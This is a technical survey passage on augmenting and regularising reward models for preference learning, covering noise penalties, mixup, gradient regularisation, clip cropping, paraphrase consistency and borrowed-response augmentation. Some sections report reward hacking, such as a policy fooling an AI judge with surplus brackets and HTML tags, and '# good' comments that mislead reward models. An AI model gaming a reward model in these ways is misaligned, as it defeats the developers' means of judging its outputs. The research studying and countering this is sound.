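Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training points and nowhere else. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), Chapelle, Weston and colleagues replace each training input x_i with a small distribution of inputs around it, its vicinity, and keep the label y_i for all of them:

vicinal risk = (1/n) Σ_i [average loss of f(x) against y_i, for x drawn from the vicinity of x_i].

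Training on vicinities is the same as ordinary training if each vicinity is a single point. For a linear model with squared error and Gaussian vicinities, it is ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty on the weights. A vicinity can have any shape. It might include rotated copies of a handwritten character, or paraphrases of an answer to a prompt.

The paper does not prove that minimising vicinal risk lowers error on new data. Chapelle and colleagues argue that success depends on how well the vicinities approximate the real distribution of inputs and on how many functions the model can represent. A restricted model can work despite badly chosen vicinities, but a very flexible one, such as a large reward model, needs well-chosen ones. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) later gave error bounds in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*.

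The early experiments suggest that perturbation helps most when data is scarce. On a breast cancer dataset with only ten training examples, a soft-margin support vector machine (a standard classifier) had an error rate of 11.1%. Vicinal training reduced this to 10.8% with vicinities of equal width, and to 9.6% with vicinities that were wider where examples were sparse. With 80 examples, the three error rates were 4.0%, 3.9% and 3.7%. For preference data, the equivalent of these wider vicinities would be to perturb unusual outputs more than common ones.

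### Noise as a penalty on slopes

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that adding a small amount of noise to a neural network's inputs acts like Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises a function's derivatives and so discourages steep or wiggly functions. The result assumes that the noise averages zero and is independent across inputs, that data is plentiful, and that the network is flexible enough to fit the average label at every point. Training with noise of variance s² then has the same solution as training without noise but with a penalty added to the loss, equal to s²/2 times the sum of the network's squared slopes.

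The same expansion works for preference pairs. Let x be a list of numbers representing both outputs, d(x) the margin, and ε the noise, with mean 0 and variance s² in each coordinate. For small noise,

d(x + ε) ≈ d + ε·∇d + ½ εᵀHε,

where ∇d is the gradient of the margin and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The loss −log σ(d) has first derivative −σ(−d) and second derivative σ(d)σ(−d). On averaging over the noise, the terms linear in ε vanish, (ε·∇d)² becomes s²|∇d|², and εᵀHε becomes s² times the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). The expected loss is then approximately

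−log σ(d) + (s²/2) × [σ(d)σ(−d)·|∇d|² − σ(−d)·tr H].

The first term in the bracket penalises steepness. The second depends on curvature and penalises narrow peaks in the reward model's score at preferred outputs and narrow pits at rejected ones. Memorising a single label could easily create such a peak or pit.

Bishop could drop the curvature term because the loss gradients from conflicting labels cancel at the solution. That argument works for pairs that annotators compare many times. But a pair with one hard label that the model is free to fit has no conflicting label to cancel its gradient, so the curvature term keeps its weight of σ(−d).

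| Margin d | Weight on squared slope | Weight on curvature |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Small noise therefore regularises the model mainly on pairs it is uncertain about and has little effect on those it ranks correctly with confidence. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) found the same weight, p(1 − p), in logistic regression, where p is the predicted probability. A model can reduce this penalty by shrinking its weights or by making more confident predictions, and the latter is undesirable if a reward model is already overconfident.

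### Larger noise

The fading weight is partly an artefact of the approximation. In a reward model that is linear in its inputs, d = w·x, where x is now the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors. If the margin on a pair is 2 and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an added loss of 0.053, close to the exact figure of 0.056. If training then triples the weights, the margin becomes 6 and its standard deviation 3. The formula now gives an added loss of only 0.011, but the exact figure is 0.062.

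With enough noise, the margin stops growing at a finite value, whereas the small-noise formula gives no such limit. Gaussian noise turns the pair into a cloud of points around x, and the same pair in reverse order into a cloud around −x with the opposite label. The log-odds that a point u belongs to the first cloud are 2x·u/s², so the best weights are w = 2x/s² and the margin on the original pair stops at 2|x|²/s². That limit is 8 in this example, where s is half the length of x, and would be 2 if s equalled the length of x.

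*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) reports a similar discrepancy for dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's inputs to zero. The standard approximation implies that the penalty decreases exponentially with confidence, but the exact analysis suggests that it doesn't decrease.

Noise can also correct the optimiser's choice in the three-option example. Each option has its own coordinate, so a comparison of options 1 and 2 has the input (1, −1, 0), and noise with s² = 0.05 is added to all three coordinates. If option 3 won its lone comparison, training ends with almost the same scores as under the squared penalty at c = 0.1, so option 1 ranks first. The noise gives option 3's coordinate a small random value in each of the thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, so a high score for option 3 would make all thousand predictions vary widely with the noise. Each of those comparisons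 has a slope weight of about 0.2, and together they amount to a squared penalty almost exactly as strong as the one at c = 0.1.

This protection depends on noise in every direction. Developers can't add Gaussian noise to words, but they can add it to the vectors a language model uses to represent them. A paraphrase is one large step in a chosen direction, so it flattens the score only along that direction. Paraphrasing options 1 and 2 would provide no information about option 3.

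### Penalising differences in score

A consistency penalty directly compares the scores of the original and altered inputs, usually by adding a multiple of [r(x) − r(x + ε)]² to the loss, where r is the reward model's score and ε is noise with variance s² in each coordinate. For small noise, the squared difference averages about s²|∇r|². This has no factor that depends on the margin, so the penalty is as strong for a confident pair as for an uncertain one.

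That holds only if the penalty applies to raw scores. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) shows that in logistic regression, penalising the KL divergence between the two predicted probabilities gives exactly the dropout penalty. Under the small-noise approximation, this penalty fades as the margin grows. For example, if an alteration raises a margin from 0 to 3, or from 3 to 6, the squared penalty is 9 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.86 in the first and 0.10 in the second. Policies are optimised on scores, not probabilities, so the raw-score penalty suits the problem better.

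Consistency penalties also need no labels, so developers can apply them to outputs that nobody has compared, including the policy's own. Chapelle and colleagues tried a version of this on an artificial problem with two overlapping classes and 20 labelled points. Requiring similar predictions near 100 unlabelled points lowered the error from 5.0% to 4.3%.

### Averaging over a group of transformations

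Rewording or reordering an input changes it too much for an expansion in small noise, so a different theory covers these alterations. It assumes that they form a group, meaning that applying any two in a row gives another alteration in the set and that each can be undone. An input's orbit is the set of all versions these alterations can produce. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of augmentation, defines an invariant distribution as one that gives the same weight to every point in an orbit.

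*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates the central theorem, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019. If the data distribution is invariant, averaging the loss over each orbit leaves its expected value unchanged and lowers its variance, because it removes the variance within orbits and leaves only the variance between them. If the loss on a pair has a variance of 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from wording, then averaging over every wording leaves 0.04. The standard error falls by about 11%, and only more pairs can reduce it further.

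GRAM's averaging over both orders of presentation fits the theory exactly, because swapping two responses twice restores the original order. Paraphrasing does not fit exactly, because a paraphrase can lose information that no later paraphrase can restore, and because some wordings are much more common than others.

Averaging over inputs also doesn't reduce the effect of luck in the labels, because every copy keeps the original label. In the three-option example, the squared penalty at c = 0.1 ranked option 1 first. If a developer adds nine paraphrases of option 3's lucky win and counts each as a separate comparison, option 3's score rises from 0.06 to 0.45 and option 1's falls from 0.46 to 0.26, so an optimiser would pick option 3 again. Giving each of the ten versions a tenth of the weight avoids this.

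### When an alteration preserves the preference

Augmenting preference data is safe even if it changes the distribution of inputs, as long as each alteration leaves the true probability of preferring each output unchanged. The true scores then still minimise the expected loss on every altered pair. Altered inputs may be over-represented, but their labels are as accurate as the original ones, so averaging over alterations can reduce variance without training the reward model towards wrong scores.

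Paraphrases often fail this condition. Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine. The preferred answer is "one tablet every six hours, and no more than four a day", and the rejected answer leaves out the daily limit. A paraphrase of the preferred answer that drops the limit is about as good as the rejected one, so the true preference is near 50%, but the copied label still marks the paraphrase as clearly better. The reward model then learns to reward some incidental difference in wording. A consistency penalty would do more damage, since it would push the complete and incomplete answers towards the same score, and a policy could then omit the limit without losing reward.

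Misspelling "receive" hardly affects the quality of a prose answer, but one wrong character in a variable name can stop a program from running. If the preferred program contains such a typo, the true preference probably reverses and the label becomes wrong. Damaging the rejected program is much safer because the label stays correct, although the margin ought to be wider.

These errors are bias rather than random label noise, because they occur on outputs with a particular defect, such as a missing detail.

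### Blending two examples

Mixup alters inputs and labels together. It blends two training examples in a random proportion λ between 0 and 1:

x̂ = λ·x_i + (1 − λ)·x_j and ŷ = λ·y_i + (1 − λ)·y_j.

In image classification, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The model learns to change its prediction gradually between examples.

When mixup blends two preference pairs that both list the preferred output first, both labels are 1 and so is the blended label. A developer has to reverse one pair to get a soft label of λ. If a linear reward model gives both pairs a margin of D, the blended margin is (2λ − 1)·D, which fits the soft label when it equals ln[λ/(1 − λ)]. That requires D = 2.1 at λ = 0.7 and D = 2.7 at λ = 0.9. Mixup therefore discourages very large margins, much as label smoothing does.

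Text is hard to blend because words are discrete. One can blend their vectors, but the result need not correspond to any sentence a person could judge. Splicing passages from two answers keeps real words but may produce nonsense that is worse than either original, in which case an intermediate label would be wrong.

One preference-learning version, *MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), avoids the difficulty by blending images. It trains models that answer questions about pictures. Each response is paired with both a clean image and a blend of two images. The policy learns to make the response more probable given the clean image than given the blend, by a required margin of about 1 − λ, where λ is the clean image's share of the blend. The required margin is 0.1 for a light blend with λ = 0.9 and 0.7 for a heavy one with λ = 0.3. Jin and colleagues contrast this with SeVa, an earlier method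 that makes the inferior example through random changes such as cropping, without controlling how much worse it is.

MergeMix creates preferences by altering inputs, so unlike ordinary augmentation, it does not depend on the alteration leaving an existing preference unchanged. It also trains the policy directly, so it provides no evidence about whether mixup makes a separate reward model harder to exploit.

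### Steep scores and excess loss

Slope penalties assume that steep scores are usually wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, makes that claim precise. Suppose the true reward never changes by more than L per unit of distance between outputs. Two outputs within distance δ of each other then have a true margin of at most Lδ. Call such a pair too steep if the reward model separates its scores by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The expected loss of the reward model then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

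2·[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P,

where P is the probability that two outputs drawn from the policy form a pair that is too steep.

On a pair that is too steep, the true preference lies between σ(−Lδ) and σ(Lδ), while the reward model's prediction lies above σ(K) or below σ(−K). The two probabilities therefore differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between them, which is at least twice their squared difference. Averaging over pairs gives the bound.

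If Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and a tenth of the policy's pairs are too steep, the excess loss is at least 0.022. The bound is loose when K is large. At K = 10, it gives 0.28 for each pair that is too steep, though the true excess is at least 3.1.

The bound is equally compatible with smoothing the reward model and with restraining the policy, since P falls if the reward model has fewer steep regions or if the policy avoids them. Steep pairs imply errors, but a reward model without them can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives every output the same score has no steep pairs, but it can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

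Ackermann and colleagues tested only the second remedy and left the reward model unchanged. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the policy's average reward with respect to the policy's weights. This favours policies whose average reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. A further theorem connects such policies to a low P, but it assumes continuous outputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, and text doesn't satisfy this assumption.

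In an experiment with a gold reward model, they periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. After each replacement the gradient first rose sharply and then declined, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs declined with it. This supports the link between flatness and accuracy, but it is a correlation within a training run. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training and also judged the finished policies against reference answers. The win rates for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 policy were as follows:

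| Restraint on the policy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with replaced reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gains were larger when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% correct and fell to 1.9% without regularisation. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. A smaller policy trained without regularisation had learned to fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and HTML tags.

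These results are good evidence for steering policies away from steep regions. They support smoothing the reward model only by analogy, because smoothing changes which outputs score highest, and nobody measured the effect of that here. Both approaches also need a sensible measure of distance between outputs. A working program and the same program with a typo are close in spelling but have very different true rewards, so a steep change in score between them is correct. Ackermann and colleagues concede that a true reward for reasoning may change this abruptly, and that their method could favour regions that are flat but wrong. If a reward model adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, the score is not steep anywhere, so neither input noise nor gradient regularisation would do much to stop a policy from writing ever longer answers.

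## Augmentation with cropped clips and paraphrased responses

The simplest kind of augmentation alters an input and trains on it with the original label. This is safe only if the alteration does not change the true preference. Cutting a few frames from a clip of a walking robot rarely changes which clip is better, but rewording a response can change which response is better.

### Cropping clips of robot behaviour

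In preference-based control, annotators compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The reward model scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, introduced temporal cropping for such clips. For each pair of 60-step clips, the method:

1. draws one random length, between 45 and 55 steps, for both clips;
2. draws a separate random starting point for each clip;
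3. trains on the two shortened clips with the original label.

The cropped clips have to be the same length because every extra step adds to a clip's score. Their starting points can differ because someone who prefers one clip would probably still prefer it if it began a moment later.

Cropping discourages a reward model from memorising a label through an accidental feature of a single step. If the whole margin comes from one step, a crop without that step has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, and reducing that loss requires evidence from other steps. At these lengths, however, steps 16 to 45 appear in every crop, so cropping has this effect only for steps near the two ends of the clip.

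SURF also pseudo-labels unlabelled pairs from the agent's past behaviour when the model's confidence exceeds 0.99, a margin of 4.6 (on some tasks 0.999, a margin of 6.9). The model trains on crops of these pairs too.

Park and colleagues added both techniques to PEBBLE, a method that learns from labelled comparisons alone. The labels came from a scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On one Meta-world task, in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects, SURF reached about 100% success with a few hundred comparisons, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF also outperformed PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks from DeepMind Control, with 100 or 1,000 comparisons.

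An ablation on the walking task, with 100 comparisons, separated the effects of pseudo-labels and cropping. Pseudo-labels improved PEBBLE substantially, and cropping helped both with and without them. The pattern was similar for opening a window and for hammering. Cropping also worked better than two other alterations on the walking task. Multiplying the robot's state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less, and adding Gaussian noise made the agent worse. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, which is large for quantities such as joint angles, so this result is weak evidence about the small noise that acts as a slope penalty.

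All these experiments measured the trained agent's performance, using success rate on the Meta-world tasks and true reward on the others. Agent performance is a more demanding test of a reward model than held-out accuracy. But, as in B-Pref, the teacher could correct the reward model through new comparisons during training.

### A crop that reverses the preference

Cropping can make a label wrong when the decisive event comes late and the crop removes it. Suppose two clips each last 60 steps. Clip A shows a robot arm reaching for a window and pushing it open in the last five steps, while clip B shows the arm resting against the handle throughout. A earns a true reward of 0.05 per step for the first 55 steps and 1 per step for the last five, for a total of 7.75. B earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 6, so the teacher prefers A.

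If both crops keep only the first 50 steps, A's total is 2.5 and B's is 5. B's crop is better, but the copied label still marks A as preferred. A crop of A beats a crop of B only if it includes at least three of A's last five steps. With the lengths and starting points that SURF draws, about 70% of crops include fewer than three.

The error may be harmless here, or even useful, because it gives reaching some of the credit for the open window. It is more damaging when the late event has little to do with what came before. If a robot walks well for 55 steps and then trips over an obstacle, crops that leave out the trip train the reward model to score the walking poorly.

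This problem seldom arises in SURF's benchmarks, because the true reward in these tasks mostly accrues at every step. That probably also explains why the method still worked with a wide range of crop lengths. On the walking task, SURF outperformed PEBBLE even with a range four times as wide as the default, though it did slightly better at twice the default width.

### Recent tests in robot control

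*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested SURF under harsher conditions. Each method received ten labelled pairs and a fixed dataset of behaviour, with no further comparisons. The table shows normalised scores for the hopper and walker, and success rates for the other tasks. VOTP is the paper's own method.

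| Task | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, expert mixture | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 |
| Walker, replay data | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| Walker, expert mixture | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 |
| Open door | 36.8% | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Open drawer | 36.0% | 57.6% | 71.2% |
| Slide plate | 15.2% | 23.2% | 57.6% |
| Sweep into hole | 36.0% | 40.8% | 57.6% |

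SURF improved performance on all four manipulation tasks but made it much worse on the hopper. Luu and colleagues think the likely cause is wrong pseudo-labels, which the reward model then learned to reproduce. This is plausible because a model trained on ten comparisons can give wrong labels with high confidence, and nothing in a fixed dataset corrects them. The largest drop in performance also came on the one task with human labels. The experiment did not test cropping without pseudo-labels, so it is not evidence against cropping.

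VOTP generates pseudo-labels without using the reward model. A video model trained on footage of everyday human activities turns each clip into a vector. VOTP then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones with similar vectors and transfers preferences from the labelled clips to the unlabelled ones. Errors in the reward model therefore cannot affect the pseudo-labels, although biases in the video model can. A real robot arm trained with five human labels lifted a banana in 5 of 10 attempts, and adding VOTP's pseudo-labels raised this to 8 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance.

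Other researchers have changed the kind of feedback instead of augmenting it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) learns from ratings of single clips. On six DeepMind Control tasks, its agents matched or beat SURF and three other methods, with significantly higher final rewards on four of them. It also cites a review which found that, from 2012 to 2024, researchers tested fewer than half of new preference-based methods on people other than themselves. Unlike scripted teachers, people disagree with each other. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on conflicting labels from crowds of annotators, using four reward experts whose outputs the model weights differently for each clip. This method had the highest average in three groups of tasks, though not the highest score on every task. Cropping would not resolve such conflicts, because each crop inherits the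 label of one annotator.

### Synonyms and inconsistent reward models

In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, an early study of augmentation for language reward models, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) first tested reward models on pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other asks for those in additive models. A reward model should score each prompt's own answer above the answer to the other prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model did so 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, while people managed 82.8%.

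ConvexDA, an augmentation method, replaces words in the responses with synonyms. It makes five altered versions of each example, represents them as points in two dimensions, and picks one at a corner of the region they span. This version replaces the original, so the training set doesn't grow. ConvexDA alone raised the score on the paired prompts from 53.6% to 56.5%. Adding a second technique, which averages scores over similar training examples, raised it to 57.3%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 75.9%.

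The gain is small partly because training on synonyms teaches a model to ignore changes in wording that preserve meaning, while the paired prompts test whether it can detect small changes that alter meaning. Shen and colleagues got a larger gain, to 64.2%, by training directly on examples in the test's format.

They also used that last reward model to train a policy. Human raters gave its answers 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for a policy trained against the standard reward model, while relevance and factual accuracy barely changed. The experiment supports the view that a more consistent reward model produces a better policy, even when its ordinary accuracy improves by only a point. They did not train a policy with the synonym-augmented reward model, so the experiment provides no evidence that synonym augmentation improves the policy.

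### Twenty-eight alterations

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested robustness more broadly by applying 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Nine use fixed templates, such as wrapping both responses in quotation marks. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. The remaining nine target particular subjects, with four jailbreak prompts, four edits to Python programs and one change to the format of mathematical answers. All 28 are meant to preserve which response is better.

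The researchers tested ten of the leading reward models as of December 2024. The table gives the accuracy of three of them before and after some of the transformations. The first two models score single responses, and the third is a generative model that compares two responses.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
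| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt in a simple cipher | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 95% → 86% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Other program appended | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

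The misleading comments are "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one. With these comments, two of the three models ranked programs less accurately than chance. This matters for policy training because a policy can freely add flattering comments to its code.

Swapping the answer formats exposed an artefact in RewardBench. In its mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts the final answer in a box, and the wrong response always puts it under a heading. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising the box. The swap lowered Skywork-Reward's score by 22 points and did not change InternLM2's.

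Some of the other losses are less worrying. A reward model that fails on a ciphered prompt may just be bad at ciphers, and a policy is unlikely to write in lookalike letters. Paraphrasing is the most ordinary change in the table that causes a large loss, but some of that loss may come from errors in the paraphrases, which a language model wrote and the researchers checked only a few of by hand.

The most accurate of the seven models that score single responses also lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to evaluate reward models trained on counterfactual edits.

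### A penalty on differences between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings of single responses instead of comparisons, so the loss is a squared error with a consistency penalty:

loss = (r(y) − s)² + α·(r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

where s is the rating and α = 10. Llama 3 70B wrote one paraphrase of each response. For comparison, they trained a second model by plain augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating:

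loss = (r(y) − s)² + (r(ỹ) − s)².

The table shows accuracy on the original pairs, accuracy on the transformed pairs and, in brackets, the loss in points.

| Subset | Standard training | Plain augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3) | 93.0% → 80.8% (12.2) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6) | 67.5% → 54.6% (12.9) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7) |
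| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2) | 79.8% → 72.6% (7.2) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7) | 85.2% → 67.0% (18.2) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8) |

The figure in brackets overstates the penalty's benefit, because a model that is less accurate on the original pairs has fewer points to lose. On Chat Hard, where the answers differ subtly, the penalty nearly halved the drop in accuracy, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the original pairs and rose by only 3.6 on the transformed ones. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one even on transformed pairs, so its smaller drop was not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 contains no dedicated safety examples. But it has no dedicated mathematics or code either, and accuracy on transformed Reasoning pairs still rose by 3.2 points.

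The penalty helped mainly with transformations other than paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, the average loss from these transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. One explanation is that many Chat Hard paraphrases blur the detail that made one answer better, in which case training could not recover the original ranking. The improvement on the other transformations suggests that the penalty makes scores less sensitive to surface features in general, which is more useful than robustness to one language model's paraphrasing.

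### Effects on the policy

Wu and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. Llama 3 70B, which had written the paraphrases, judged the results. Outputs chosen with the penalised reward model beat those chosen with the standard one in every setting, winning up to 59% of the time.

Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of responses that differed in length by at most three tokens. The penalised model's win rate was 58% for best-of-64 on RewardBench prompts, 57% for best-of-64 on prompts from another dataset and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. Each figure is based on 100 to 250 responses, so its standard error is about 3 to 5 points. The gains for best-of-64 are therefore probably real, but the result for the fine-tuned policy is indistinguishable from a tie.

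These results show that a reward model with lower accuracy on the original benchmark can select better outputs, but not that the penalty prevents overoptimisation. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only 3.2 from the original policy, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and the researchers did not track quality as optimisation increased. They also did not report policy results for plain augmentation, so the only evidence that a penalty works better than extra examples is the accuracy table.

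### Is the penalty better, or just stronger?

In that table, the penalty beats plain augmentation on transformed pairs in all four subsets. But the two losses have more in common than they appear to, because plain augmentation already contains a consistency penalty. Write a for the score of the original response, b for the score of its paraphrase and m for the average of the two. Then a = m + (a − b)/2 and b = m − (a − b)/2. Substituting these into the augmented loss and expanding the squares, the cross terms cancel, leaving

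(a − s)² + (b − s)² = 2(m − s)² + ½(a − b)².

The first term fits the average score to the rating, and the second penalises the difference between the scores, with a weight of one half. Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10 in their explicit penalty, which is 20 times as large. Because the augmented loss also counts the fit to the rating twice, their penalty is 40 times as strong relative to that fit.

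The experiment therefore compared a weak consistency penalty with a strong one, as well as two forms of loss. Strength clearly matters, since raising α made the model more robust to a transformation that puts the better response above the prompt and tells the model to ignore that response. Wu and colleagues do not report training with the explicit penalty at a weight of a quarter, or adding a stronger penalty to plain augmentation, either of which would test whether the form of the loss matters too.

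A stronger penalty also makes bad paraphrases more harmful. Suppose half the answers to a medical question mention a daily limit, which raises their true rating by g. The answers are otherwise equal, and one in ten paraphrases of the complete answers drops the limit. With plain augmentation, the loss is lowest when the model scores complete answers 0.95g above incomplete ones. With the explicit penalty at α = 10, this gap shrinks to 0.33g. Complete answers still score higher, but a longer or more confident answer without the limit could more easily outscore them.

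Such errors probably explain only part of the accuracy lost on the original pairs. Plain augmentation, with its weak penalty, already accounts for 3.1 of the 4.2 points lost on Chat Hard and 4.8 of the 5.7 lost on Safety. Most of the loss therefore came with the paraphrases themselves. The stronger penalty improved robustness considerably and lost about one more point on each.

For reward models trained on comparisons, the case for an explicit penalty is better than this experiment suggests. Let d₁ be the margin on the original pair, d₂ the margin after paraphrasing both responses, and m now the average of the two margins. For small differences, the total loss on the two pairs is approximately

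−2 log σ(m) + ¼·σ(m)σ(−m)·(d₁ − d₂)².

Like the slope penalty from small noise, this hidden penalty fades as the model becomes confident. It also applies only to margins. If some phrase adds 2 points to any response, paraphrasing both responses to include it leaves the margin unchanged. Plain augmentation therefore doesn't penalise this bonus, and a policy could still gain 2 points by using the phrase. Paraphrasing only one response in each pair would expose the problem, as would a penalty on the scores themselves.

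### Altering embeddings instead of words

Another way to avoid bad paraphrases is to alter each response's embedding, the vector that a language model uses to represent it, instead of its text. LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), compresses the vector to a short code (16 numbers in the paper), adds Gaussian noise and expands the result into a new vector. Each altered pair keeps its label, and a small network learns to score the vectors.

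Unlike paraphrasing, this method comes with a bound on how much an alteration can reduce the preference margin. With high probability, the true margin of an altered pair is at least the original margin minus two terms. One grows with the size of the noise and the square root of the code's length, and the other grows with the error from compressing and expanding the vector. Near ties are therefore the least safe pairs to alter. If the two terms add up to 0.5, a pair with a margin of 2 keeps at least 1.5, but a pair with a margin of 0.3 could reverse.

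The "true" margin in this theorem comes from the best scoring network that the preference data could support, so any bias the annotators share would carry over unchanged to the altered pairs.

Tao and colleagues tested LENS with 1,000 labelled pairs from each of two datasets, using best-of-16 sampling to compare reward models. LENS did better than methods that generate new responses and label them with a language model, and it generated data 18 times as fast. Those methods don't paraphrase existing responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise in the embeddings works better than Wu and colleagues' penalty.

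## Augmentation with swapped prompts, ties and counterfactual edits

Crops and paraphrases keep the annotator's label, so they also keep any bias in it. To break the link between an artefact and preference, a developer needs comparisons in which the artefact appears on the losing side, or on one side of a tie. Existing datasets contain too few of these, so researchers build them and label each pair according to how they built it.

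### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which a preference label can have two causes. One is how well the responses meet the needs of the prompt, which depends on both the prompt and the responses. The other is artefacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which depend only on the responses. Ordinary training can't always separate the two causes, because both responses in a pair address the same prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by favouring the response with more words.

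Moving a response to a different prompt destroys its relevance but leaves its artefacts intact. RRM (short for robust reward model) uses this by shuffling the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four more from two other prompts. Six responses form 15 pairs, which get their labels from three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the annotator's label stands (1 pair).
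- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if the annotator had rejected it (8 pairs).
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

The rule for the eight mixed pairs assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt. This is often wrong where safety matters. Suppose a user asks how to build a weapon and the rejected response explains how. A refusal written for another dangerous prompt would be a better answer, but the rule labels the explanation as preferred. Ties can likewise rate a safe response and an unsafe one as equal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest filtering the new pairs with a safety model.

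### Diluting an artefact

According to Liu and colleagues, training on the augmented data removes the causal link from artefact to label. To test this claim with a simple count, suppose the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" opens 10% of preferred responses and no rejected ones. In the original data, whenever only one response has the phrase, that response wins. The table shows the expected number of pairs of each kind per original pair, after the eight mixed pairs are added.

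| Comparison | Phrase only on the winner | Phrase only on the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.10 | 0 |
| Own preferred response against two borrowed preferred ones | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Own preferred response against two borrowed rejected ones | 0.20 | 0 |
| Own rejected response against two borrowed preferred ones | 0 | 0.20 |
| Own rejected response against two borrowed rejected ones | 0 | 0 |
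| Total | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The winner now contains the phrase in 56% of the pairs where only one response has it (0.48 out of 0.86), down from 100%. A model whose only input was the phrase would give it a bonus of ln(0.48/0.38) = 0.23. With training on the original pairs alone, the bonus would grow without limit.

But a reward model can also use whether a response is on topic, which predicts the winner of every mixed pair. Once the model scores on-topic responses far above off-topic ones, the mixed pairs have almost no loss left, so they stop counteracting the phrase's bonus. Augmentation adds no new pairs in which both responses are on topic, so the phrase still predicts the winner of those pairs 100% of the time, and its bonus can start growing again.

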